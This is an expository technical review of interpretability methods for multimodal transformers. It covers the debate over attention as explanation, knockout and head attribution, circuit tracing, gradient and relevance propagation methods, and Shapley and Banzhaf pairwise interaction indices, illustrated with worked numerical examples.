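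### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention weights is over whether they show which individual tokens mattered, a simpler question than whether they reveal links between tokens. Jain and Wallace (2019) began it with *Attention is not Explanation*, which studied models for classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model processed the words in sequence with a recurrent network, then weighted them with a single attention layer.

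Jain and Wallace first ranked the words by attention, compared the ranking with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out, and usually found weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be treated as the reason for it.

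Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the model as it was, so the alternative weights did not come from any model that someone had trained. They ran tests of their own:

- They trained models with uniform weights. On some datasets accuracy hardly suffered, so attention couldn't explain much there in the first place.
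- They retrained models from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary.
- They trained complete models to give nearly the same predictions as the original with very different weights. This was possible to a degree.
- They passed the weights on to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. The original weights helped it more than the adversarial ones.

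"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that attention can be *an* explanation even if it isn't the only possible one. Xi and colleagues cite both this paper and "Attention is not Explanation" as evidence that raw weights are unreliable, but "Attention is not Explanation" supports that claim much better.

The models on both sides of this dispute had one attention layer on top, while a multimodal transformer has dozens, with residual connections around them. This gives the transformer many more ways to produce the same answer with different weights, so the doubts about attention probably apply more strongly to it. The dispute was also about the importance of individual words. One layer with one query gives each word a single score, which is a first-order attribution, and neither paper tested whether a weight between two tokens matches their joint effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence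 therefore doesn't extend to pairs of tokens without new evidence.

The testing method does carry over. Before interpreting an attention map, one can replace the weights and check whether the model still works.

### Attention sinks and replaceable weights

Some patches attract attention whatever the question is. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them visual attention sinks. These patches are irrelevant to the text, yet they receive high weights from many words. They can be recognised by unusually large values in a few fixed entries of their vectors, and cutting the attention to them hardly changes the model's performance. A common explanation is that the softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when nothing is relevant.

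A simple check is to compare the heatmaps of several words. If the same patch of lawn has high attention for "red", "is" and the question mark, it is probably a sink. But a background patch with high attention can still hold useful information. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that some background patches contribute to the answer. They suspect that the vision encoder stores information about the whole image there.

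Xi and colleagues went further and replaced the attention scores themselves. In selected heads and layers of the language model, they substituted the vision encoder's attention map, a measure of how much detail each patch contains, or plain Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy with noise on VMC-Bench, a collection of 9,018 multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets:

| Model | Layers | Unchanged | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads |
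|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 74.3% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 48.7% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 66.8% | 67.8% | 30.1% |

The selected heads make up 30% to 60% of the heads in these layers. Noise in the selected heads does no harm on average, and Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the visual attention in current models is redundant.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. LLaVA-OneVision loses more than half its accuracy when noise replaces the attention weights in every head (last column). The choice of layers also matters, since noise in layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces accuracy to 36.3%. Xi and colleagues chose the heads and layers by comparing settings on VMC-Bench, so the small gains in the table may come from picking the best of several settings. The noise also changes only the weights. The patches' value vectors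 still reach the text in different proportions, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads carry no visual information.

The finding still makes heatmaps harder to trust. A heatmap from one of the selected heads might look sensible, with a bright spot on the ball, even though the model would have done as well with random weights in its place.

Some evidence, however, suggests that attention is related to success. Xi and colleagues drew links between patches that attend to each other with a weight of at least 0.1, using 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers about objects in photographs. Patches of the object in question were part of 13.1% of the links for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. Object size may explain part of this difference, since large objects cover more patches and are easier to recognise.

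### Cutting connections

Attention knockout is a more direct test. It blocks the link from a query to a key, the same way decoders block attention to later tokens, then runs the model again to measure how the answer changes.

Cutting a connection also changes the remaining attention weights. In the first section's example, "red" had weights of 0.24 on "ball", 0.67 on the ball patch and 0.09 on the grass. Without the connection to the ball patch, the softmax raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. If the answer changes, it may be because the patch is missing or because the weight on "ball" has tripled. Kim and colleagues therefore leave the connection in place and replace the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 other images. The head keeps a natural spread of attention but gets no information about the current image.

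*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) applied knockout to LLaVA-family models answering questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between groups of positions, such as from the question to the image, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. General information about the image passed into the question tokens in the lower layers. Information about the specific objects in the question followed in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the combined information moved to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

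The depth up to which these connections matter varies. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares two interventions on items that the model answered correctly with a clean photograph and wrongly with a blurred, noisy or dark one. The first cuts all connections from the text to the image from a given layer onward. The second gives the model the degraded photograph and restores the clean vectors of the image tokens at one layer. Each method gives a depth after which the image tokens no longer matter much. For LLaVA the two depths agreed to within two layers, and for Qwen2-VL the comparison was inconclusive. For Gemma 4 12B they were about four layers apart on the MMBench benchmark but showed no separation on GQA. A statement such as "the image enters the text by layer 15" may therefore depend on the intervention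 and the task as well as on the model.

Kim and colleagues tested single attention heads in ten models from four families, using 200 photographs, each with one main object that the model could name correctly in one word. Disabling one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Other heads can compensate for a disabled one, so a small drop doesn't mean that the head contributed nothing.

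Their alternative, head attribution, disables many heads together. For each photograph they cut the image off from a random 75% of the heads, recorded the logit of the right answer and repeated this 10,000 times. They then fitted a linear model,

$$\hat\pi(x)=\sum_n\theta_nx_n+b,$$

where $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is disabled. The logit is scaled so that 0 means all heads disabled and 1 means all intact. The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the head's contribution. On combinations of heads held back from the fitting, the model explained between 77% and 92% of the variance on average, depending on the network.

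To check the coefficients, Kim and colleagues switched on heads in descending order of coefficient and counted how many it took to recover 80% of the logit. Head attribution needed fewer heads than choosing them at random, by attention weight, or by the effect of disabling each head alone. They had to disable many more heads to destroy the answer than they had to switch on to recover it. This gap widened in larger models, which suggests that the models have spare routes to the answer.

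These experiments also test attention weights. Across heads, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between the total weight on the image and the coefficient $\theta_n$. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers put high weights on the image but contributed little. Across image tokens, the correlation was higher, at 0.70 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, the attention map in that comparison weighted each head and each text position by its measured effect, so the attention weights correlated well only after the interventions had shown which of them to use.

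Kim and colleagues then found that the image information goes to the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn, and to the colon after it. Letting only these text positions receive it preserved 97.7% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 82% in InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Almost nothing went to the question itself, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The tasks may explain this, since "What is the main object in the image?" names no object for the model to look up, whereas many GQA questions name one. For this test, Kim and colleagues had also kept only the heads needed for 80% of the logit, which may have removed weaker routes through the question.

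The method takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to reasoning or to locating objects.

### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing tries to describe what information passes along the connections. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-4B-it, a vision-language model with 34 layers in its language part. For each feed-forward network, they trained a substitute called a transcoder, which imitates the network's output using a large set of features. Only 48 features are active for any one token, and many respond to a recognisable concept such as a planet. For a given photograph and prompt, the method builds a graph in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Experts then group similar features by hand to produce a readable circuit.

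In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. In another case, the model counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand. The graph linked visual features of a hand directly to features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. Features that combined visual and verbal concepts appeared only from around layer 20.

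The Mars experiment is good evidence that those features affect the answer. The broader claims rest on one model, manually annotated circuits, and changes in output that the researchers judged by inspection. The hand example could also mean the method missed a feature for six.

The graph can also fail to distinguish an interaction from simple addition, because Yang and colleagues freeze the attention weights and all other nonlinear steps at their values for the given input. Contributions then add up exactly, as in the first of the two small models above. For example, a feature that becomes active only when both "red" and the ball patch are present could be computed as $\max(0,\,x_r+x_p-1)$, where each $x$ is 1 if the token is visible and 0 if it is hidden. It equals 1 with both tokens and 0 otherwise, so their interaction is 1. The frozen graph shows one arrow of strength 1 from each token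 and a constant of −1. These arrows are correct for the complete input, but a feature computed as $x_r+x_p-1$, which has no interaction, would have the same ones.

### Why a connection that the model needs is not an interaction score

Knockout shows that a connection matters, which an attention map cannot do. But the drop in the output combines a token's own effect with all its joint effects. In the three-token example, suppose that all information from the patch reaches the answer through connections to the last position, and that cutting them has the same effect as hiding the patch. The score then falls from 8 to 1, and this drop of 7 is the sum of all the coefficients that involve the patch. The drop would be the same in a model where the patch added 7 regardless of the words.

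The connection may also join tokens other than the ones whose interaction we want to explain. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models needed the link between the image and a colon. Information from the important words in the question reaches the colon through other connections and is combined there with information from the image. The colon itself has no meaning to combine with the image. A score for the colon and an image patch is therefore weak evidence of how "red" interacts with that patch.

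The absence of a drop is no better as evidence, because if two routes carry the same information, cutting either one changes nothing. Bhutani and colleagues found layers where restoring the clean vectors of either all image tokens or all text tokens was enough to recover the answer, so each set holds what the model needs at that depth.

To get an interaction score from knockout, one has to repeat the cut with a word hidden. With "red" hidden, cutting off the patch lowers the score from 3 to 0, a drop of 3, compared with 7 when "red" is visible. The difference of 4 is the interaction between "red" and the patch while "ball" is visible. This calculation takes four runs of the model, and the three altered runs could hide tokens in the input instead of cutting attention. But cutting attention helps locate the interaction, because one can cut at a chosen layer and see whether the joint effect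 still passes through there.

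## What is gained by combining attention with gradients or relevance scores?

Composite methods make an attention map specific to one answer, which rollout can't do. They work backward from the chosen answer to compute gradients or relevance scores, then use these to weight the attention maps.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

The usual method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of one output with respect to that weight. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were set to zero.

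The estimate is exact for the previous section's additive model, where "red", "ball" and the patch have attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and readout values of 2, 4 and 5 for "yes". These values are also the gradients, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.2, 0.4 and 4.0, which add up to the score of 4.6. If a second readout, for "no", gives the same vectors values of 3, 1 and −5, the products are 0.3, 0.1 and −4.0. The attention weights are unchanged, but the patch now lowers the score for "no".

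Most composite methods set negative products to zero. The map for "no" then shows only the two words and omits the patch, which is the strongest evidence in the input. The methods probably clip negative values partly because they multiply maps from several layers, and two negative links in a row would otherwise produce a positive one.

Clipping before averaging can also exaggerate a link. If a link has a product of +1.0 in one head and −0.8 in another, its average is 0.1, but clipping the negative product to zero first raises the average to 0.5.

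Multiplying by attention also doesn't help when the gradient is zero, because the product is still zero. Suppose either of two patches is enough for the answer, and the score is $3(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)$, where each $x$ is 1 if the attention to that patch is intact and 0 if it is cut. With both intact, both gradients are 0, so neither patch appears on the map, even though cutting both lowers the score from 3 to 0.

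### Four relevance matrices

Early composite methods worked only for self-attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the idea to models with cross-attention. For each attention layer, they reduce the heads to a single map,

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\bigr],$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads.

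The method then goes through the layers from first to last and keeps four matrices up to date:

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^{tt}$ | words | words | identity |
| $R^{ii}$ | patches | patches | identity |
| $R^{ti}$ | words | patches | zeros |
| $R^{it}$ | patches | words | zeros |

At the start, every token contains only itself and nothing from the other modality. A self-attention layer in the text changes two of the matrices:

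$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A\,R^{tt},\qquad R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar A\,R^{ti}.$$

The second update accounts for the fact that when one word draws on another, it also receives whatever that other word has already taken from the image. The image side uses the same two rules with the letters swapped.

When words attend to patches in a cross-attention layer, the updates are

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A\,R^{it}.$$

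The second of these allows one word to become relevant to another through the picture. The bars on $\bar R^{tt}$ and $\bar R^{ii}$ mark a normalization that subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues introduced it because multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values small, and they wanted a token's own content to count as much as all the content mixed in from other tokens.

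Take the words "red" and "ball" and two patches that each show half of the ball. Nothing has mixed before the first cross-attention layer, so both normalized matrices are the identity and $R^{ti}$ simply becomes that layer's map. Suppose the next layer is text self-attention, in which "red" draws on "ball" with a relevance of 0.5:

$$R^{ti}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

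$$R^{ti}+\bar A\,R^{ti}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6+0.5\times0.2&0.1+0.5\times0.3\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.25\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row is for "red", whose relevance to the two patches rises from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.25. Each increase is half of the relevance "ball" already had to that patch.

A second cross-attention layer would apply the normalization. The text matrix $R^{tt}$ now has an entry of 0.5 that links "red" to "ball". It is the only entry in its row apart from the identity, so dividing by the row's sum turns it into 1, as it would an entry of 0.01. If the layer has the same map as the first cross-attention layer, it adds 0.6 and 0.1 to the row for "red", and 0.8 and 0.4 to the row for "ball". The row for "ball" gets more than its own 0.2 and 0.3 because multiplying by the transposed matrix also adds the 0.6 and 0.1 from "red".

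Chefer and colleagues explain an answer by reading the row of relevance scores for the classification token. Many transformers add this token to the input and predict the answer from its final vector. In LXMERT the token belongs to the text, so its row in $R^{tt}$ gives a score for each word and its row in $R^{ti}$ gives a score for each image region. VisualBERT puts all tokens in one sequence, so it needs only one large matrix and the first update rule, and the explanation is again a single row.

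### The masking tests of 2021

Chefer and colleagues tested the scores on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models from 2019, with 10,000 random questions from the validation set of the VQA dataset. They removed the tokens of one modality step by step, kept the other modality complete, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the least relevant tokens go first, accuracy should stay high. If the most relevant go first, it should fall quickly. The results for LXMERT were:

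| Modality and order of removal | 2021 rules | Transformer attribution | Raw attention | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 60.08 | 58.64 |
| Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 59.21 | 57.23 |
| Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 37.99 | 32.05 |
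| Text, most relevant first (lower is better) | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 34.14 | 39.29 |

Transformer attribution, an earlier method by the same three researchers, weights attention by propagated relevance as well as gradients. Grad-CAM, which was developed for image classifiers, here weights the heads of the last attention layer by their gradients.

The new rules come first in every row, but by very different margins. On text, they beat raw attention by more than 10 points but barely beat transformer attribution, which applies nearly the same rule there. On images, where the cross-attention rules matter, they beat raw attention by only 2 to 3 points. The image test has little room for large differences because the model can still answer many questions from the text alone, even with the whole image removed. LXMERT also uses only 36 regions per image, and the top region was usually the same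 when Chefer and colleagues left out parts of their method.

The VisualBERT results are shown as curves instead of areas. The new rules were again close to transformer attribution, and clearly better in the text test.

They tested variants to see which parts of the method matter. When the most relevant image regions are removed first, a lower area under the curve is better. Replacing the earlier matrices with each layer's result, instead of adding the result to them, raised this area from 51.10 to 60.40, which is worse than rollout. Leaving out the normalization lowered it slightly, to 50.60. Adding propagated relevance brought no benefit, so they recommend leaving it out.

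The cross-attention rules made more difference in DETR, a model that finds objects in images. Chefer and colleagues turned each object's row into an outline. Their method had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for transformer attribution and 0.1 for rollout. They lowered the overlap required for a correct outline from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

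### Weighing attention against the residual connection

The 2021 rules add each layer's contribution to the old relevance at full strength. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, object that attention changes some tokens a lot and others hardly at all. They weight the two parts instead:

$$R\leftarrow\alpha R+\beta\,\bar A R,\qquad \beta=1-\alpha.$$

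They also rescale each row of $\bar A$ to sum to 1, so that each entry is a share of the relevance. To find $\alpha$, they multiply the vectors that enter the attention step by their gradients, do the same with the vectors that leave it, and compare the positive parts. If an entry's positive part is 3 before the step and 1 after it, the residual connection's share for that entry is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. $\alpha$ is the average of these shares over all tokens and vector entries.

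This makes the weighting coarser than it sounds. A whole attention step shares one $\alpha$, so a word that attention has completely changed gets the same weighting as a comma it has left alone. Kibria and colleagues recommend the approach for letting modalities contribute unequally. It can do so in a cross-attention layer, where $\beta$ weights the other modality, but in a self-attention layer it only balances a token's old content against the mixture.

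Huang and colleagues report that their method outperforms the 2021 rules in masking tests on visual question answering and captioning. They ran the tests on CLIPmapper, a model they built for this purpose from frozen CLIP encoders and a few trained layers on top, so the result may not hold for models that other people use.

### Passing relevance through the attention step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of the answer and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The principle is that the contributions in every layer add up to the predicted logit, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). If a neuron adds inputs of 3 and 1, and its share of the score, called its relevance, is 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. A nonlinear function of a single number passes its relevance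 on unchanged. According to the same paper, early versions of LRP for transformers left out the feed-forward networks, as ALTI does.

Attention is harder to handle than a sum because it multiplies the weight by the value vector, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has special rules for this step. In the previous section's second small model, for example, "red" raises the weight on the patch from 0.2 to 0.8, and the patch contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. If the weight and the value each receive half of this contribution, 2.0 goes to the patch through its value vector. The other 2.0 goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced the weight, and some of it can then reach "red". A method that multiplies this layer's weights by their gradients treats the weight of 0.8 as fixed, so it gives "red" nothing here.

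In practice AttnLRP takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the idea to forecasting models, writes it as

$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde\nabla_x z,$$

the input multiplied by a modified gradient of the output $z$. The modifications are local changes to the backward rules at nonlinear functions, attention layers and normalization layers.

The result is a signed score for each input, so evidence against the answer stays visible. But the scores are still first-order attributions, as Baniecki and colleagues point out. In their example, a small transformer adds integers, and AttnLRP assigns scores of opposite sign to a minus sign and the number after it. The two scores don't show that the minus sign affects the output only through the number.

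### CLIP's similarity score

A dual encoder like CLIP has no cross-attention, so the new part of the 2021 rules does not apply. $R^{ti}$ stays at zero, and only the self-attention rule within each encoder is left. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the method as a baseline, under the name GAME, in *Grad-ECLIP*, an extended version of a 2024 conference paper. They found that it often produced confusing heatmaps on CLIP, as rollout did, and they attribute this to the attention maps, in which a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

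Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, explains the similarity $S$ between an image and a caption. CLIP's image vector comes from a class token that collects information from the patches. Grad-ECLIP looks at the last attention layer and gives patch $i$ the score

$$H_i=\max\Bigl(0,\;\lambda_i\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}\Bigr),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the patch's value vector, $o_c$ is the same entry of the attention output at the class token, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the patch.

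Suppose the ball patch has the value vector (2, −1) and $\lambda=0.9$. If the gradient for the caption "a red ball" is (0.5, 0.2), the patch scores 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.72. For "a blue ball", a gradient of (−0.3, 0.1) gives −0.63, which the method sets to zero. The patch's value vector and attention weight are the same in both cases because CLIP's image encoder has no access to the caption, so the map depends on the text only through the gradient.

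Zhao and colleagues compute the weight $\lambda_i$ by skipping the softmax and rescaling the raw query-key scores to run from 0 to 1. For scores of 8, 6 and 2, the softmax gives about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while rescaling gives 1, 0.67 and 0. Rescaling spreads the map over more patches, but the map then describes a model with different attention from the real one.

The Grad-ECLIP paper tests its maps by removing or restoring image pixels in order of importance and recording how well CLIP classifies the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Grad-ECLIP had the best combined result, but on the restoration test it was no better than CLIPSurgery, which compares the features of each patch with the caption. A version with every $\lambda_i$ set to 1, which removes attention weights from the formula, did slightly worse but still beat the other baselines. Most of the gain on CLIP therefore seems to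 come from gradients and value vectors, and little from attention.

The same calculation on the text encoder scores the words of the caption for a given image. For "a dog is playing with frisbee" and a matching photograph, "dog" and "frisbee" score highest, and the heatmap highlights the corresponding regions. The method scores words and regions separately and computes no link between them, so a reader who matches a word to a region is inferring that link. Grad-ECLIP also works on BLIP, another image-text matching model. It does not work directly on models such as ALBEF that add fusion layers after the encoders, because it assumes a linear step from the last attention output to the final vector.

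### Models that write their reasoning

A text-generating model can use information from the picture indirectly, through words it has already written. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model's reasoning mentions "wearing" and "badge", and the visual evidence is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path through the written words raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

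GLIMPSE, a composite method from 2025, averages gradient-weighted attention over layers and generated tokens to explain a whole response. VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues propose, is a close relative that uses value vectors instead of gradients. It has three steps:

1. For each pair of tokens, it subtracts from the earlier token's value vector the average for its modality. It then measures how far the rest, weighted by attention, points in the direction of the update at the later token, and keeps only positive results.
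2. It adds up the direct and indirect paths. With the pair scores in a matrix $W$ and a factor $\gamma$ that weights paths by length, the sum is $\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$. The series ends by itself because information only moves forward in the text.
3. It hides the whole image, the whole prompt and then both, and rescales the image scores to match the importance of each modality for the response.

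The third step deals with a bias toward text in joint rankings of image and text tokens. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two of the other methods had no image patch in their top ten tokens, and much of the ranking consisted of option letters, punctuation and words from the question.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that depend on the picture. Each cell gives the likelihood of the original response, averaged over the steps of two tests. The first number is for restoring tokens, starting with the highest-ranked (higher is better), and the second is for removing them in the same order (lower is better).

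| Method | Ranking image tokens only | Ranking image and text together |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.501 / 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.529 / 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.554 / 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 / 0.352 | 0.581 / 0.180 |

AttnLRP beats rollout in all four comparisons, so propagated relevance still helps in a current model. FlashTrace, which follows relevance through generated words for a limited number of steps, is better than AttnLRP only on the joint ranking. VTRACE has an advantage on the joint ranking because its third step uses the same kind of drop in likelihood that the test measures. The image-only results don't have this problem, since rescaling all image scores by one factor doesn't change their order. The 2021 rules aren't among the seven baselines, so the comparison can't show how well they would work on such a model.

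VTRACE's third step also measures an interaction and then divides it between the modalities. In the three-token example, the drops are 7 for the patch, 7 for the two words and 8 for all three tokens, so the interaction between text and image is 7 + 7 − 8 = 6. VTRACE uses the drops only to calculate each modality's share, 4 for the image and 4 for the text, and doesn't output the 6.

### Do the matrices contain cross-modal interactions?

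Composite methods capture cross-modal pairs, as Kibria and colleagues say, in the sense that $R^{ti}$ has one number for each word-patch pair and that number depends on the answer. But the number measures how much relevance passes from the patch to the word's position, without subtracting what either token does alone. As an interaction score, it can be too high or too low.

The score $R^{ti}$ can link a word and an image patch that do not interact. In one model, the position of "red" collects information from the patch with a fixed weight of 0.5, and a linear readout of that position turns the patch's full value vector into 4 points. The weight times its gradient is 2, so $R^{ti}$ links "red" and the patch with a score of 2. Hiding "red" replaces its vector with zeros, but its position still collects information from the patch. The patch adds 2 points whether or not "red" is visible, so the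 interaction is 0.

The opposite happens in the model where "red" controls the last position's weight on the patch. The interaction between "red" and the patch is 3, but their entry in $R^{ti}$ is 0 because "red" never attends to the patch. If an earlier layer carried "red" to the last position, the gradient for that layer's attention weight would include the effect. "Red" would then have a score in the last position's row, separate from the patch's score.

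Huang and colleagues come closer to a pair score with what they call a modified interaction map. For each attention layer between the modalities, they trace both ends of every link back to the original words and patches and add up the results. They then multiply the word-to-patch map by the patch-to-word map, so a pair scores high only if relevance passes both ways. In the captioning version of CLIPmapper, the image can't attend to the text, so this product would be zero for every pair. The product also doesn't measure the difference between joint and separate effects. Neither does a text-only method that Kibria and colleagues class as composite, which scores two words from different paragraphs by multiplying their importances and the similarity of their vectors. Two important words with similar meanings would score high even in a purely additive model.

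The masking tests on LXMERT used only the classification token's row and removed tokens from one modality at a time. They support reading that row as a first-order map, but they don't test whether the entry for "red" and the ball patch is accurate. The 2021 rules and the variant by Huang and colleagues also clip negative values in every layer, so neither method can show a negative interaction, such as the one between a word and a patch when either alone is enough for the answer.

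## How can pairs be scored by hiding parts of the input?

Masking methods subtract the effect each token has alone, which composite methods never do. Masking requires a way to hide tokens and a numerical output to measure, such as a logit or CLIP's similarity score.

To score "red" and one patch of the ball in the question with 201 tokens, one picks a random set $S$ of the other 199 tokens to leave visible. This set is the context. Applying the interaction formula for two tokens on top of this context takes four runs of the model and gives the pair difference

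$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\bigl[v(S,i,j)-v(S,j)\bigr]-\bigl[v(S,i)-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S,i)$ is the output when token $i$ is visible along with the tokens in $S$.

One repeats this for many contexts and averages the results.

In the three-token example, "red" and the patch have only two contexts. As calculated earlier, the pair difference is 2 with "ball" hidden and 4 with "ball" visible. The interaction indices below are all weighted averages of these two numbers and differ only in the weights.

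### Four ways to weight the contexts

The Shapley interaction index gives every context *size* the same total weight. With $n$ tokens, its formula is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ without $i$ and $j$. In the example each context has a weight of 1/2, so the score is 3. What sets this index apart is a recursive property: the score equals the Shapley value of "red" in a game where the patch is always visible, minus its Shapley value in a game where the patch is always hidden. Here that is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The scores do not add up to the output, however. The three pairs score 2, 3 and 3, which already makes 8 before any single token has received anything.

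Shapley-Taylor scores do add up. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines them by averaging over random orders of the tokens, as the Shapley value does. A pair's context is the set of tokens that come before both of its members. "Ball" comes before both "red" and the patch in a third of all orders, so the score for "red" and the patch is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 4 = 8/3. Each single token keeps only the effect it has alone, which is 0 for each word and 1 for the patch. The pairs score 5/3, 8/3 and 8/3, and the total is 8. The index is distinctive in assigning any joint effect of three or more tokens entirely to pairs, a property that *Technical Note* (2020) calls interaction distribution.

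Faithful Shapley interactions come from fitting a simpler function to the model, with a constant, one term per token and one per pair. The function must match the model exactly when all tokens are visible and when all are hidden, and as closely as possible when only some are hidden. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proves that one choice of weights for these partial masks gives an index that keeps the basic properties of the Shapley value, including adding up to the output. In the example, the pairs again score 2, 3 and 3, but the single scores are now −1/3 for each word and 2/3 for the patch. "Red" has a negative score although it does nothing alone, because the fit has to offset what it assigns to the pairs.

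The weighted Banzhaf index leaves each other token visible with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the rest. With $p=0.7$, the score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. This index also comes from a fit, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) obtains it from the highest-order coefficients of the best weighted least-squares approximation. The approximation doesn't have to match the model exactly for any set of visible tokens, so the scores don't add up exactly.

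| Index | Weight with "ball" hidden | Weight with "ball" visible | Score for "red" and the patch | Share of a four-token effect that each pair receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/3 | 1/3 | 8/3 | 1/6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Faithful Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/10 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 0.49 |

The differences come entirely from the triple. "Red" and the patch have a Möbius coefficient of 2, which every index counts in full. The coefficient for all three tokens is also 2, and each index passes a different share of it on to the pair: a third gives 8/3, a half gives 3 and 0.7 gives 3.4. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general form,

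$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}q_{|T|}\,m(T),$$

where $q$ is the share for sets of each size. In a model without any effects of three or more tokens, all four indices would agree.

A pair score therefore has the same weakness as a single-token score, because it can include effects that depend on other tokens. A weighted Banzhaf score of 3.4 can come from two tokens that interact only with each other, or from two tokens whose joint effect depends heavily on a third. In a transformer with a couple of hundred tokens, much of each pair score could come from interactions within larger groups.

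None of the four indices has a direction. In their paper on meta-attributions, Baniecki and colleagues add one by measuring how much hiding token $j$ changes the *score* of token $i$. They keep $i$ visible, treat its score under some existing method as the output, and compute the Shapley value of $j$ in that game. If the existing method is the Shapley value, the result is half the Shapley-Taylor index in each direction. The patch's score of 11/3 then splits into 1 of its own, 4/3 from "red" and 4/3 from "ball".

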